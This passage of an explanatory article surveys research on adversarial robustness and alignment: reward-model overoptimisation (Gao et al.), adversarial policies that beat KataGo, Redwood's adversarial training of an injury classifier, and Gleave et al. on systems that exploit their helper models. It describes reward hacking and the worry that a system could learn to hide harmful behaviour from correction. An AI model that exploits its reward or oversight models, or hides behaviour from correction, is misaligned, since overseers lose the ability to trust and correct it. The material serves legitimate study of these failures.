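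Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

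They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they took the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They called this distance d and found that the gold score followed a simple formula for each method:

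best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

The original model's average score is set to 0. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation cancels it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, returns to 0 at d = 5 and then becomes negative. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell that the gold score is falling.

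Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values up to n = 1,000, where d is about 2.4. They then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2, and found them accurate.

This is good evidence for Goodfellow's prediction, because nobody designed an attack and best-of-n doesn't use a gradient. Gao and colleagues showed that ordinary noise in the proxy would not explain the decline. If the proxy were the true score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps.

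The similarity to adversarial images is looser than the shared mechanism suggests. A person could easily notice that an answer is much too long, unlike an imperceptible change to an image. The gold scores also came from a network with the same general design as the proxies, so the two may share errors that people would not make. Gao and colleagues did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

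Larger reward models had a lower β, and more comparison data also reduced the damage. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy noticeably more, since the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model for models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Developers often penalize this distance, but in these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

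### Superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers and language models may be fragile only because they are not yet good enough at their tasks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any person. Go also seemed to favour the defender, because an attacker can only make legal moves and KataGo had trained against itself, an opponent that was always trying to win.

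Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could query the network to predict KataGo's replies when planning a move. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

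The researchers blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one step of the search, so more visits mean deeper analysis. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing well. A Go expert on the team learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer assistance. The adversary transferred less well to two other superhuman programs, winning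 6.1% and 3.5% of games against them.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but with further training it won 47% of games against a defended network at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was the cause. The table gives results for newly trained adversaries that still used rings.

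| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

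The defences had some effect. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and the network trained for nine rounds rarely lost to the earlier adversaries in its series. But new adversaries could still win with slightly different rings, which people find no harder to handle. The networks had learned to counter particular rings but not the general principle, much as Inception v3 had learned to resist one-step attacks but not iterated ones. Another adversary used a method without rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

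These results show that superhuman ability is not enough to make a system robust. They do not show that every capable system has such a weakness, because the Go programs learned in similar ways, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. The connection to alignment is indirect, because the adversary exploited errors in an opponent rather than in its own reward, which correctly counted wins. But it found those errors by trial and error, as Goodfellow expected a reward-maximising agent to do.

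### Whether larger models are more robust

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes two opposing predictions from 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI expected networks trained by gradient descent to retain "weird squiggles", errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and did not think any realistic amount of additional computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work if the network and its training data were large enough.

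For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a steady improvement with size:

attack success rate in per cent = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

By this formula, attacks succeed about 34% of the time on a model with 100 million parameters and about 21% of the time on one with a billion. But the average covers random perturbations, masks, pasted objects, and corrupted or restyled pictures. The average mostly measures how well models handle unusual inputs, not whether a determined search can still find an error, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

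Increasing size has improved robustness less consistently in language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined how robustness changes as models, attacks and defences grow. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), it found that larger models tend to be only slightly more robust, and that adversarial training helps mainly against the type of attack used in training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that increasing a model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters gave strong protection against attacks that need many resources, but left it almost as vulnerable to attacks that need few. Attacks developed on open language models can also transfer to closed ones.

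The measurements most relevant to alignment concern reward models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared versions of one reward model with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter version was generally the hardest to attack, and one kind of attack succeeded more often as the models grew. Larger reward models were more robust in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but those experiments used ordinary optimisation rather than deliberate attacks. Greater size may therefore help against ordinary optimisation but not much against deliberate attacks.

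*Ironing Out the Squiggles* tentatively agrees with Christiano, largely because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues. They adversarially trained image classifiers, then computed perturbations that fooled those classifiers. The perturbations had an L2 norm of up to 30, compared with a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. These perturbations also changed which category people saw, while random ones of the same size did not. If an attacker can fool a classifier only by changing what people see, the classifier's error is not peculiar to machines.

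A commenter objected that adversarial training only treats symptoms. Designers must specify which attacks are possible and know the right answer for every attacked input, and neither is realistic for a system that searches the whole world for ways to raise its score. The Go experiments support this objection, because training on known attacks did not protect against close variants. Reznik and colleagues' finding that robust classifiers can still disagree with people is another reason for caution.

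### Adversarial training where one failure is too many

Christiano had also suggested adversarial training as a way to prevent catastrophic failures, and he later proposed an experiment to try it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues ran the experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model read three sentences from a story and wrote the next one. A classifier then had to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury, and each injury it let through counted as a catastrophe.

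The attacks had no perturbation budget, so contractors could write any text they liked. The training had three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted as safe.
2. A language model paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also accepted.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score, based on its gradient, and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

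After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far. The table compares the original classifier with the final one.

| Measure | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious passages missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

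Adversarial training roughly doubled the work needed to find a failure. It made no measurable difference on ordinary passages, but the classifier had missed only two injurious ones before this training, so the test was too small to detect much improvement. Misses were rare mainly because the threshold was strict: the classifier rejected any passage it scored above about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, which meant discarding about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little harm in this task, because the language model could write another sentence, and people rated the filtered continuations about as highly as unfiltered ones.

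The contractors' successful attacks also became less blatant. In the worst of ten examples against the original classifier, a character was revealed to have lost a hand, while the worst against the final one only implied that someone's father had died earlier. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they produced examples with more direct injuries. The contractors had tended to submit borderline cases, so training had covered the clearest failures poorly.

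A system that fails after 26 minutes of searching is far less reliable in the worst case than Christiano wanted. This doesn't prove the approach is hopeless, because the classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to do substantially better, though not to solve the problem.

### What the weaknesses mean for alignment plans

Most alignment proposals use one machine-learning system, a helper, to train or check another. In *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and colleagues concluded from the Go and story experiments that such proposals may fail if the main system can exploit the helper.

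They rated the risk by the main system's ability to exploit the helper and by how much its training would encourage this. They considered the risk high for learned reward models, for the reason Goodfellow had given. They rated it low to medium for imitation learning, where a system copies human demonstrations, and for tools that only inspect a finished system. However, a developer who keeps retraining a system until it passes inspection is indirectly optimising against the inspection tool.

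Gleave and colleagues gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. These personal estimates explain why, rather than rely on a solution, they wanted more research on alignment methods that still work when the helpers have weaknesses.

In an online discussion of the argument, one critic replied that RLHF needs a reward model that is accurate for the answers the language model currently gives, not one that withstands every attack. When the language model starts to exploit an error in the reward model, people mark down the resulting answers and developers update the reward model. On this view, poor robustness just means that training needs more human feedback, and larger models have tended to need less. This still requires people to be able to recognise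 the bad answers.

A defender of the original argument partly accepted this but thought the number of corrections needed could be enormous. If the reward model generalizes from each correction, a modest number may be enough. If people have to correct most errors one by one, the number could grow exponentially. The Go networks are closer to the second case, since they needed new training for each variation of the ring.

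Gao and colleagues had already estimated the benefit of fresh feedback. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, their formula predicts

gain in gold score = β · d · ln k

With β at 0.1 and d at 10, ten rounds add about 2.3 to the score and 100 rounds about 4.6. Human feedback therefore helps, as the critic said, but each further gain of 2.3 takes ten times as many rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and must fail when the rounds become very short. They also found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of comparison data, on which the dispute depends, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still points out this gap.

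The newer methods the critic also pointed to, which train a language model directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, do not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of the gold score.

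The two sides also disagreed about how much harm an exploited reward model would do. The critic expected it to lead mostly to useless answers, which companies would have a commercial reason to fix. The defender worried that rewarding harmful behaviour, even temporarily, could strengthen a part of the system that works against its designers. Later corrections might then teach that part to hide instead of removing it. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

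Carlini gave alignment researchers more general advice in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress" on what looked like a simple problem. His example was a defence from a leading security conference that classified small photographs with 92% accuracy. He changed one character in the attack code, which reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy fell to 5%.

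Carlini urged his audience not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset of the adversarial example problem", meaning one that cannot be solved without solving adversarial examples. Alignment is harder to test than image classification because nobody has a formula for an unacceptable answer, whereas an image has a correct label. He said he could usually tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but that nobody knew how to do the same for a language model. He allowed that text might be easier to defend, since an attacker has far fewer possible changes to choose from.

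Stanislav Fort, who works on robust image classifiers, drew the opposite lesson in 2024. He described image robustness as a small version of alignment. In both cases, people try to teach a machine a skill or values that they cannot write down, and the machine appears to have learned them until someone searches for exceptions. Image robustness is the more limited problem and has established tests, so Fort wanted safety researchers to solve it first. He doubted that adversarial training would be enough, because it corrects failures one at a time.

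Carlini and Fort agree that the problems are similar and that alignment is the harder one. Fort's plan depends on finding a solution for images that also works elsewhere. The defences tried so far often fail even against a different attack on the same system, which favours Carlini's advice for anyone who needs results soon. But following that advice requires finding an alignment method that still works when its learned parts make errors, and Gleave and colleagues presented such methods only as a direction for research.
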